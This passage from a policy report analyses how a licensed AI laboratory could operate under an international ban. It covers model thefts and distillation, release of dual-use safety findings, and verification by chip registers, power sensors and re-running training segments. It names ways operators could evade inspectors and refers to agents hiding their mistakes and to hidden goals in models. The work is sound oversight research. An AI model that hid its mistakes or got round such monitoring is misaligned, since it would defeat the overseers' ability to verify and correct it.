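*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known case that copying nuclear weapons is slow. They interviewed weapons designers and compared the histories of national programmes. Even with help from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union took about four years after 1945 to test a bomb, while the Manhattan Project had taken only about three. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still took from 1947 to 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a country building its first bomb partly has to reinvent it, because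 designers rely on judgement they learn from one another.

The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of skill, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to find uranium, build reactors and recover from a war. Espionage could have saved Soviet scientists a year or two even if all of that slowed them down.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Soviet scientists struggled to move anthrax production from one site to another, even with written instructions and help from the people who developed the process. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 made nobody ill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that secrecy damages the programme it protects, because people in separate compartments cannot learn from each other. Secrecy would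 hinder work in a licensed laboratory in the same way.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for a generation, the skill would fade and the weapons would be, in a limited sense, "uninvented". The skill of training the largest AI models might fade in the same way during a long ban. A licensed laboratory that trained such models would keep the skill alive and teach it to new staff, while one that only examined existing models would preserve much less of it.

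### Which precedent AI resembles

An AI method is closer to the bomb-design principles Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union than to a process for growing anthrax. Code runs the same way on any suitable computer, and an engineer who has misunderstood an idea can often find out within hours by training a small model. Living cultures are far less predictable, and mistakes in growing them take longer to show.

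The transformer design illustrates how much one idea can contribute. Google researchers described it in 2017 in about ten pages of text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 models of other designs and estimated how much more computation the others would need for the same performance. The median estimate was 7.2 times as much (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of progress in the field.

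Suppose a new idea of that value leaked during a ban. Sixteen undeclared H100 chips would need about two years to complete a training run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOPs. With the idea, they could produce an equally capable model in about 100 days.

More recent experiments suggest that the gain from an idea depends on how much computing power its holder has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. That number is shaky because the largest model they trained had only 29 million weights, but the trend implies that an idea like the transformer would help a state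 with a large stock of chips much more than a small group hiding 16 of them. The worst leak might therefore be to a government that had signed the treaty and was considering breakout.

AI developers also have tacit skill, which is one reason so few people can lead the training of a frontier model. The need for this skill would slow a group of amateurs, but it is less of an obstacle to an established company or a state that employs former company staff. It gives no protection once a model's weights have been stolen.

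Knowing that an AI method works can help others reproduce it, even if the details are secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model and kept the training method secret. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. OpenAI's announcement probably helped DeepSeek choose its direction, but the US government says DeepSeek also copied from American models, so it is hard to know how much the announcement alone helped.

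### Thefts and copying in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of the chips into a supercomputer. Ding told potential investors in his Chinese start-up that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

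A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant or expected to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret counts stood. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Even so, Ding kept it going for about a year with ordinary access, which ought to worry a laboratory's security staff.

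Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In a more recent case, a recording device turned up on 30 September 2026 behind a television in an executive meeting room at OpenAI. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations. Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that he had entered no known plea, and he is presumed innocent. OpenAI says that nobody took weights, source code or customer data. Whatever the court decides, a hidden microphone could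 record a method being discussed aloud, and limits on network traffic would not prevent that.

Outsiders can also use a restricted model without stealing it. In April 2026 a group reportedly gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model by guessing its online location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Despite the headline, the weights stayed with Anthropic.

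The largest transfers have come through models' normal interfaces. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of doing it to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba.

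American security agencies take the same view. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. Both sources call for some caution, because Anthropic is accusing its competitors and the agencies' advisory contains a dating error. It says DeepSeek's copying took place by mid-2025, but its list of models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The general finding does not depend on that list.

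A licensed laboratory has no customers, so it could close this route almost completely, but publishing its evidence might reopen it. Twenty thousand agents each writing 100 tokens a second produce about 170 billion tokens a day. The agencies say the Chinese companies took "billions of tokens" in total. A complete public log of one large experiment could therefore be an excellent training set for a rival. The agents' written reasoning would be especially useful to copy, and alignment researchers elsewhere would especially want to read it.

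### One finding and four ways to release it

Safety research can make AI more powerful. In the earlier example, a MAGIC method makes small networks easier to understand but would also strengthen the largest models. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that reviewers vet such results, but don't say what the reviewers should do with a result that is both useful and dangerous.

Suppose the laboratory invents a training method that compares an agent's explanation of each step with the activity inside its network and penalises mismatches. The share of tasks in which the agent hides a mistake falls from 30% to 3%. The agent also wastes less effort, so training takes a third of the computation.

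**Full publication** would let every lawful developer build more honest agents and let independent scientists check the claim. It would also make every chip three times as effective for training. A secret run that takes 16 H100s two years would take eight months, and no later decision could reverse this. Regulators could compensate by cutting the training ceiling to a third and the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 chips to five, but they could do this perhaps once or twice before the limits covered ordinary computers.

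Review before release would give reviewers a chance to notice the threefold saving. They would need to measure it at several model sizes, because a modest gain on small models may be much larger on big ones, as it was with the transformer. The biggest tests might themselves require a licensed laboratory. The review could also spread the method before anyone had approved its release, because the MIRI draft makes controlled research available to a division in which every party has a representative. A small panel would be safer, with a deadline so that it could not suppress an awkward result by failing to decide.

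**Releasing the conclusion without the method** would make it public that training can cut hidden mistakes from 30% to 3%, which governments could consider when deciding how long the ban should last. Other scientists could not check the figure or apply the method, and rivals would learn that the problem has a solution. The laboratory could recover some of the benefit by applying the method itself to lawful models that developers sent in, but the developers would have to trust the laboratory with their weights.

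**Release only to signatories** would give the method to the states that have the most chips and are most capable of breakout. It would also increase the number of people who know the method. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 people and 39% with 500. Scher and colleagues mention an intelligence-sharing rule that forbids recipients from passing information on without the originator's permission. This would help a little, but only if every recipient followed it.

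The best choice for this finding is probably to review it, then publish the test that detects hidden mistakes but hold back the training method until regulators have lowered the ceilings. It might be impossible to separate the two, since a good description of the test could suggest the method. Many other results would be easier to handle. For example, a finding that a popular safety technique fails is usually of little use to a rival, and the laboratory should publish it quickly.

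### Secrecy laws and their limits

The American law on nuclear secrets is the strictest model. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government decides that publication is safe. The restriction covers even a private citizen who works the information out at home. The act provides for fines and prison. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for restricting AI research.

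The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no security clearance and had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months, until other publications printed similar material and the government dropped its case as moot.

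A born-secret rule would be harder to introduce for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons research began inside a secret government project, whereas thousands of people already know how to train language models, and textbooks explain it. The rule could realistically cover only discoveries made after the ban. Even then, a court might struggle to decide which improvements count, because almost any advance in machine learning could save some computation.

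Invention secrecy orders have a narrower reach. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies forbid an inventor to disclose or even use an invention described in a patent application. Agencies have placed hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents. But the orders don't cover AI researchers who post a method online or keep it as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

The third tool is the rule on "deemed exports". An American organisation that shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States needs an export licence, as if it had sent the technology abroad. This could slow the spread of methods from an ordinary company. In a laboratory where Chinese, American and European scientists work together, an everyday conversation between colleagues would count as an export. The founding treaty would have to exempt discussions within the site and apply the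 rule when technology leaves it.

These laws are all American, so other parties would need their own. A spy who gets home is also usually hard to prosecute. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, when he was already running Pakistan's enrichment programme, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

Punishment is also the wrong response to an accidental discovery. A student doing lawful work could happen upon a method that needs far less computation. Scher and colleagues would require each country to set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries. The reports would then go to the treaty's research division. The student would have to know the channel exists and trust that using it won't end their career. A licensed laboratory could help by testing the discovery, telling the student within weeks whether it is dangerous, and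 recording who found it first.

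## How inspectors would check a licensed laboratory

Other governments would probably tolerate a licensed laboratory only if they could check what happens inside it. Their inspectors would need to know that the staff run the experiments they declared, that the site's computers do nothing else, and that nobody has hidden more computers elsewhere. Inspectors could reasonably start with computing hardware, because data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that hardware takes up space and power, that states can deny it to an owner, and that anyone with access can measure its capacity.

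The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most useful procedure. They wrote it mainly for medium-sized training runs, but a larger run allowed under an exception would also need the technical body's oversight, so a licensed laboratory could follow much the same steps.

### One experiment, from declaration to pause

In the earlier example, where auditors try to find an oversized model's hidden goal, the team first declares its code, data and planned FLOPs. The technical body's staff read the material on site or through a secure system that logs their access. If the team withholds data, the staff can refuse the run for that reason alone. They also approve a set of small changes in advance, so the team doesn't have to ask permission for every adjustment.

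Inspectors from the United States and China then review the plan on site, and either country's inspectors can refuse written approval or ask for changes. They also check the code against the treaty's list of approved techniques, so the exemption would have to cover any new way of planting or finding a hidden goal.

During training, the technical body can monitor the run and ask for saved copies of the model, including the finished one. Testing these copies is sensible, but handing them over would take forbidden weights out of the building designed to contain them. The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the compliance information it receives, unfiltered, which, read literally, could include the copies. A licence should require inspectors to test the copies inside the laboratory.

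If the tests reveal worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. Either country could therefore veto a pause at a laboratory on its own soil. One solution would be for the inspectors' approval to expire after, say, each tenth of the planned computation. The run would then stop unless both countries signed again.

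### What inspectors would watch continuously

Inspectors would start by counting chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country registers the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its declared clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, and updates the register at least every 90 days. A country must give 14 days' notice and receive approval before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise, a laboratory could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

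Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the machines, while sensors measured power, heat and network traffic. Hardware mechanisms, built into the chips or added later, could record what the chips do or switch them off remotely. If these measures gave too little assurance, the chips would have to stay off, with continued checks to confirm it.

No simple formula converts a laboratory's power readings into FLOPs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI chip may use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. Inspectors therefore have to compare the readings with those the declared work should produce.

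A recent experiment suggests that this comparison can work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model. A detector built only from these recordings caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among the permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

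At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large hidden run would affect many chips at once. The method can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the normal pattern. Kimpson tested only whether the method could detect that training was taking place, but a laboratory licensed to train models would need a detector that could tell one training run from another.

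Limiting the connections between chips would help inspectors rule out large training runs on some of the machines. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text, but not the data needed for a large training run across groups. A laboratory could reserve such groups for experiments with finished agents, and inspectors could then concentrate on the chips used for training.

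Inspectors could also record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that makes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of the traffic. The operator must later show that the declared work matches the fingerprint. The design is only schematic, but an isolated laboratory would be a good place to try it because little traffic should cross its boundary.

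### Re-running declared work

A laboratory could declare one training run and carry out another. Inspectors can check for this by repeating parts of the run. The laboratory saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring copies at random. Starting from the earlier copy, they run the declared code on the declared data and see whether they get the later one. The laboratory must commit to its records before it learns which pairs the inspectors have chosen.

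The arithmetic is the same as for escapes from several laboratories. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance is much lower when fewer segments are false.

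| Share of segments that are false | Chance of catching one with 300 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 100% | About 60 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every false segment they re-run. If they recognise only half, their chance of catching a cheat in the 1% case falls from 95% to 78%. Inspectors are likely to make some mistakes because the same training code can give slightly different results on different chips, or even on the same chip. They have to allow for small differences, and a cheat may be able to stay within that allowance.

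Suppose the laboratory divides a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs into 10,000 equal segments. Re-running 300 of them would take 3 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 22 days on 16 H100s and less than three days on 128. The inspectors also need computers that both sides trust, so that the laboratory cannot rig the test and the inspectors cannot steal the model. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve.

Random sampling is a poor defence against splicing, in which a cheat joins the records of two runs and presents them as one. Only the segment at the join is false, so re-running 300 of 10,000 segments would have a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues recommend also checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

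A laboratory might cheat by choosing the training data or their order so that a false record appears to reproduce correctly. Putting the data in a verifiably random order defeats many of these tricks, but this doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Developers often train autonomous agents this way, so the check is weaker for some of the systems a licensed laboratory would most want to study.

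### Undeclared chips

Inspectors can re-run declared work to show that it took place as described, but this cannot show that the operator did nothing else on other chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding hidden chips the part of enforcement most likely to fail as violations require less computation.

The table combines their description of sites of different sizes with the training speed used earlier for the 16-chip cluster.

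| Hidden site, in H100-equivalents | What an observer might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of demand and unusually large cooling equipment | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About four months |

A site small enough to pass for a supermarket could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling in under two weeks. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of businesses use as much power as a container of 100 chips.

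Sales records help narrow the search. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. These estimates rely on public information, so intelligence agencies may well do better. The search would become easier over time if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory.

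### Interviews, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

People can reveal what sensors miss. The MIRI draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers. Both countries could also place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government may supervise an interview to prevent misconduct, but a scientist whose government is cheating is unlikely to speak freely in front of its officials.

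Protected whistleblowers would have another way to report. The draft covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives who may suffer because of a disclosure. It promises them secure reporting channels, with the option of anonymity, as well as asylum and safe travel. It also voids any contract that would silence them, so MAGIC's non-disclosure agreements would need an exception for reports to inspectors.

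Whistleblowing works best against large conspiracies. If each person who knew of a violation had a 5% chance of reporting it, at least one report would be almost certain with 100 people, but the chance would be 23% with five. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which a frightened team might not do. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

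A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection. The Executive Council considers the evidence, and if it agrees to inspect, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host country and the requesting country must approve the inspection team.

A site could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed in twenty-four hours, but it could delete a model or send it over a network. The draft does not require the site to disconnect during that time. At the licensed laboratory, resident inspectors could avoid the delay by sealing the network and storage as soon as someone raised the alarm.

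The Council's voting rule is a more serious weakness. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modelled, handles this better by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country's territory. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning about AI from the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, in which the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal. The draft's limit is higher, but the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres at least as large as the 100-chip container. Inspectors could not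 search them at random and would need good information about where to look.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. Three of these, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, could begin with little preparation. The other three rely on security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data sent between chips, and sensors that measure the chips from outside. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

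Scher and Thiergart similarly judge that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often do without them. One promising device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, could probably be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

Scher and colleagues estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state afraid of being caught would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. The two-to-five-year estimate comes from a 2024 report, and they kept it in full because they saw so little progress by late 2025. They hope that fitting devices to existing chips would take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

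Existing chip security is not reassuring. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the secure areas on current AI chips can help prove what a single chip ran, but do not yet support work spread across several chips, as in any large training run.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances. Some could be verified on existing hardware, although others would need major investment. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in the law journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on both developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. The technical evidence supports this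 claim more strongly for development than for deployment.

A single laboratory is easier to inspect than a whole industry. Its founders could install inspectors and sensors before the first chip arrived, and could afford to discard insecure hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, a laboratory with 10,000 chips would pay $300 million. The laboratory could open with people doing most of the checking and add better hardware later, but it could not offer the same assurance about chips elsewhere.

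### Smallpox stocks and nuclear plants

The closest working precedent is the WHO's supervision of the two smallpox repositories, at the CDC in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian institute near Novosibirsk. Scientists there need the WHO's approval for research on the live virus, and a WHO advisory committee reviews the work. International teams inspect the repositories' safety and security every two years. An AI laboratory could likewise have one group approve its experiments and another inspect the building.

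Inspectors visit the authorised smallpox laboratories every two years, which would be far too long between visits for AI, since a team could train and delete many models in that time. The smallpox inspections also cover only the authorised sites, so they missed the forgotten vials at the NIH campus in Maryland. The supervision has lasted longer than its founders expected because governments, which agreed in 1996 to destroy the stocks by 1999, have repeatedly postponed the date.

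Nuclear inspection is a better model for continuous checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, it uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera shows who came near it. Laboratory inspectors could use both on racks of AI chips and on the cabinets that hold spare drives.

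The better example for resident inspectors is a domestic regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two at every American commercial nuclear power plant. A licensed laboratory would need more than two, since the United States and China would each want someone present whenever a sensitive experiment ran.

Seals and cameras work well for uranium because any that is removed will be missing from the stock. In an AI laboratory, they could show that no chip or drive had left, but not that nobody had copied a file, since copying leaves the original in place. Inspectors would also depend on outside help to find a second, undeclared laboratory. The IAEA discovered Iran's undeclared enrichment work with the help of satellite images and documents that governments supplied, as well as its own monitoring of declared sites.

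### Secrets, ideas and the use of finished models

Inspectors can become a security risk because they must see all the code to approve a run. The ban on removing storage devices would not stop them from describing a new method when they return home. A laboratory could reduce this risk by letting only a few inspectors read the code, while others count chips and watch the sensors. The code readers would need the same vetting as the laboratory's senior scientists, and their governments would still receive their reports.

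Monitoring devices create a similar problem because a network sensor could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design and take apart a random sample of the devices. For re-running sensitive work, they propose a computer room with two layers of control. The inspectors look after the machines inside, while the laboratory controls the outer room and checks what leaves. Bribery could still defeat this arrangement, but the laboratory already runs that risk with its own staff.

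Ideas are much harder to inspect than machines. Two researchers could work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard without using an AI chip, and no camera outside the room would reveal it. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but not necessarily one this small. Interviews and whistleblowers are the main defence, and neither is dependable against a small, loyal group.

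Harmful use of a finished model is also difficult to detect, because a model that designs a better training method may leave only a page of text, whereas training leaves a new set of weights. Agents have become far more capable since 2025, when Scher and colleagues doubted that existing models could do much of this work, so inspectors can no longer rely on that assumption.

Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the agents' work to confirm that the laboratory's logs are genuine. They would then have to judge what the work was for. If 20,000 agents ran for a 30-day month, they would produce 14.4 million agent-hours of work. A single hour of forbidden research would have about a 0.002% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300 hours. Reading all the work would require other AI systems that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart see promise in such systems, but think they depend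 on favourable developments in AI. Until such systems are available, it would be safer to license smaller groups of agents whose work people can review.

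## When permitted research hides a prohibited programme

Inspectors can find out what a laboratory did more easily than why. The reason matters when a treaty judges an activity by its purpose, because the same experiment can then be lawful in one programme and forbidden in another. A ban on autonomous AI with an exception for safety research would have this problem.

### A treaty that judges by purpose

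The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins that they cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though both require largely the same knowledge. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that people who design defences have to understand how a germ infects, how it resists drugs and how well it survives in the air.

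The treaty's main prohibition does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing weapons, but American and Soviet diplomats left the word out of the final text. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher, tells this history in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. In 1970 he had asked whether anyone could tell offensive from defensive research, and concluded that it was perhaps possible but depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He later conceded that this was circular, since an inspector visits a laboratory to learn what kind of programme it belongs to.

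### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director until he defected in 1992, told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that the whole programme involved more than 60,000 people (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). A later article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also citing Alibek, puts the two staff figures at 40,000 and 70,000. The discrepancy is hard to resolve because the Soviet documents remain secret.

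The cover was convincing partly because much of it was true. About half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Some of the others did not know at first what they were working on. In 1974 Vladimir Pasechnik was given a laboratory, an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 scientists for what he thought was basic research. He learned the laboratory's real purpose only once it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) reports that the KGB told scientists the United States was still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same.

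Biopreparat also exploited an international exemption. The WHO allowed the Soviet Union to keep smallpox virus at one institute in Moscow, which did no weapons work. In the late 1980s Alibek oversaw a plan to move the official stock to Vector, the Siberian institute where Biopreparat was developing smallpox as a weapon, to give Vector a "cover story" for having the virus. Vector is now one of the two smallpox repositories that the WHO inspects. These are the closest precedent for a supervised laboratory, but Vector's history shows that official permission can be sought as cover for a prohibited programme.

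Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since the anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and had gathered a good deal of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik's defection to Britain in 1989 persuaded their leaders to act. The convention did not provide for inspectors, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Bush and Margaret Thatcher instead confronted Mikhail Gorbachev directly, and he invited a British and American team to visit.

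David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, describes the visits in a chapter of the *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Long negotiations over the terms gave the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991, officials at one institute kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. At Pasechnik's old institute, officials said the machines for milling germs into fine powder were for grinding salt. At Vector, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials contradicted them.

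Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to further visits. The visitors found large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs, and containment stricter than the current work required. But Russia never opened its military laboratories, and Kelly considers the agreement a dramatic failure.

The purpose test was only part of the problem, because the treaty also gave trained visitors no right to enter, although they recognised suspicious equipment once inside. From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001 and that December demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). According to openDemocracy, the United States had doubts partly because vaccine makers and weapons makers need much of the same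 equipment, so a visit might prove nothing.

### The American projects of 2001

Weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria. It had no fuse, and the testers filled it with harmless substitutes.
- In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy. It made two pounds of harmless bacteria similar to anthrax, in particles small enough to inhale.
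- In Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to recreate a Russian anthrax strain that had killed vaccinated hamsters.

International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001) records the government's justification. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said the military needed to know whether its vaccine worked against the Russian strain, and Russia had not supplied a sample. Government lawyers had reviewed the work and officials had briefed Congress. She said the treaty allowed small quantities for defensive purposes, and secrecy kept hostile states from learning about the work. She also said nobody in the United States had made the strain yet, although the Pentagon intended to go ahead once the reviews were complete.

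The bomblet was the hardest project to defend. Enemark notes that the treaty's exception for peaceful purposes covers germs and toxins, but a separate paragraph bans any delivery device "designed" for hostile use. He compares the bomblet to a rifle, which is still designed as a weapon even if its owner uses it to stir paint. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, agreed that they had never meant to allow such devices for defence. A 1990 American law exempts peaceful delivery systems, which may explain why government lawyers approved the project. *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"*, in The American Prospect, reports that the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg considered the two Pentagon projects permissible.

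The government's account of its motives is plausible. Jefferson was to make a gram or less of anthrax, whereas Alibek describes Soviet stockpiles of hundreds of tons. But other governments had to trust Washington's account. A European official told Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done the same. In 2005 the State Department cited Chinese studies of airborne bacteria when it accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme. An American centre was planning similar studies at the time. The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment* warns of a "biological security dilemma", in which defensive research alarms rivals and could start an arms race.

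A secret alignment project could have the same effect. If one government learned that another was training deceptive agents in private, it would have little reason to believe the purpose was to detect deception.

### Chemicals and the use of numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also restricts chemicals according to their intended use, but it adds numerical limits. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. It may make them mainly at a single small-scale facility, where no production vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the equipment must not be set up to run continuously. A few other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year each.

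The government must declare the facility and report each year on what it made and what it plans to make. International inspectors visit and can install monitoring instruments. They can compare the stock with the declaration without judging anyone's intentions. The limit on vessels also prevents the site from quickly producing a large arsenal if its government changes its mind.

These limits suit weapons that armies would need in bulk, but the permitted amount is still dangerous. If 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill, a tonne is about 100 million fatal doses. The limits also do little against a small undeclared supply. In 2018 attackers used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile the year before.

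An AI treaty could set a similar national limit on the computation that exempt experiments may use each year. This would work for large training runs, but a cap on stored weights would offer little protection because one copy of a dangerous model is enough to cause harm.

### Research whaling and the test of design

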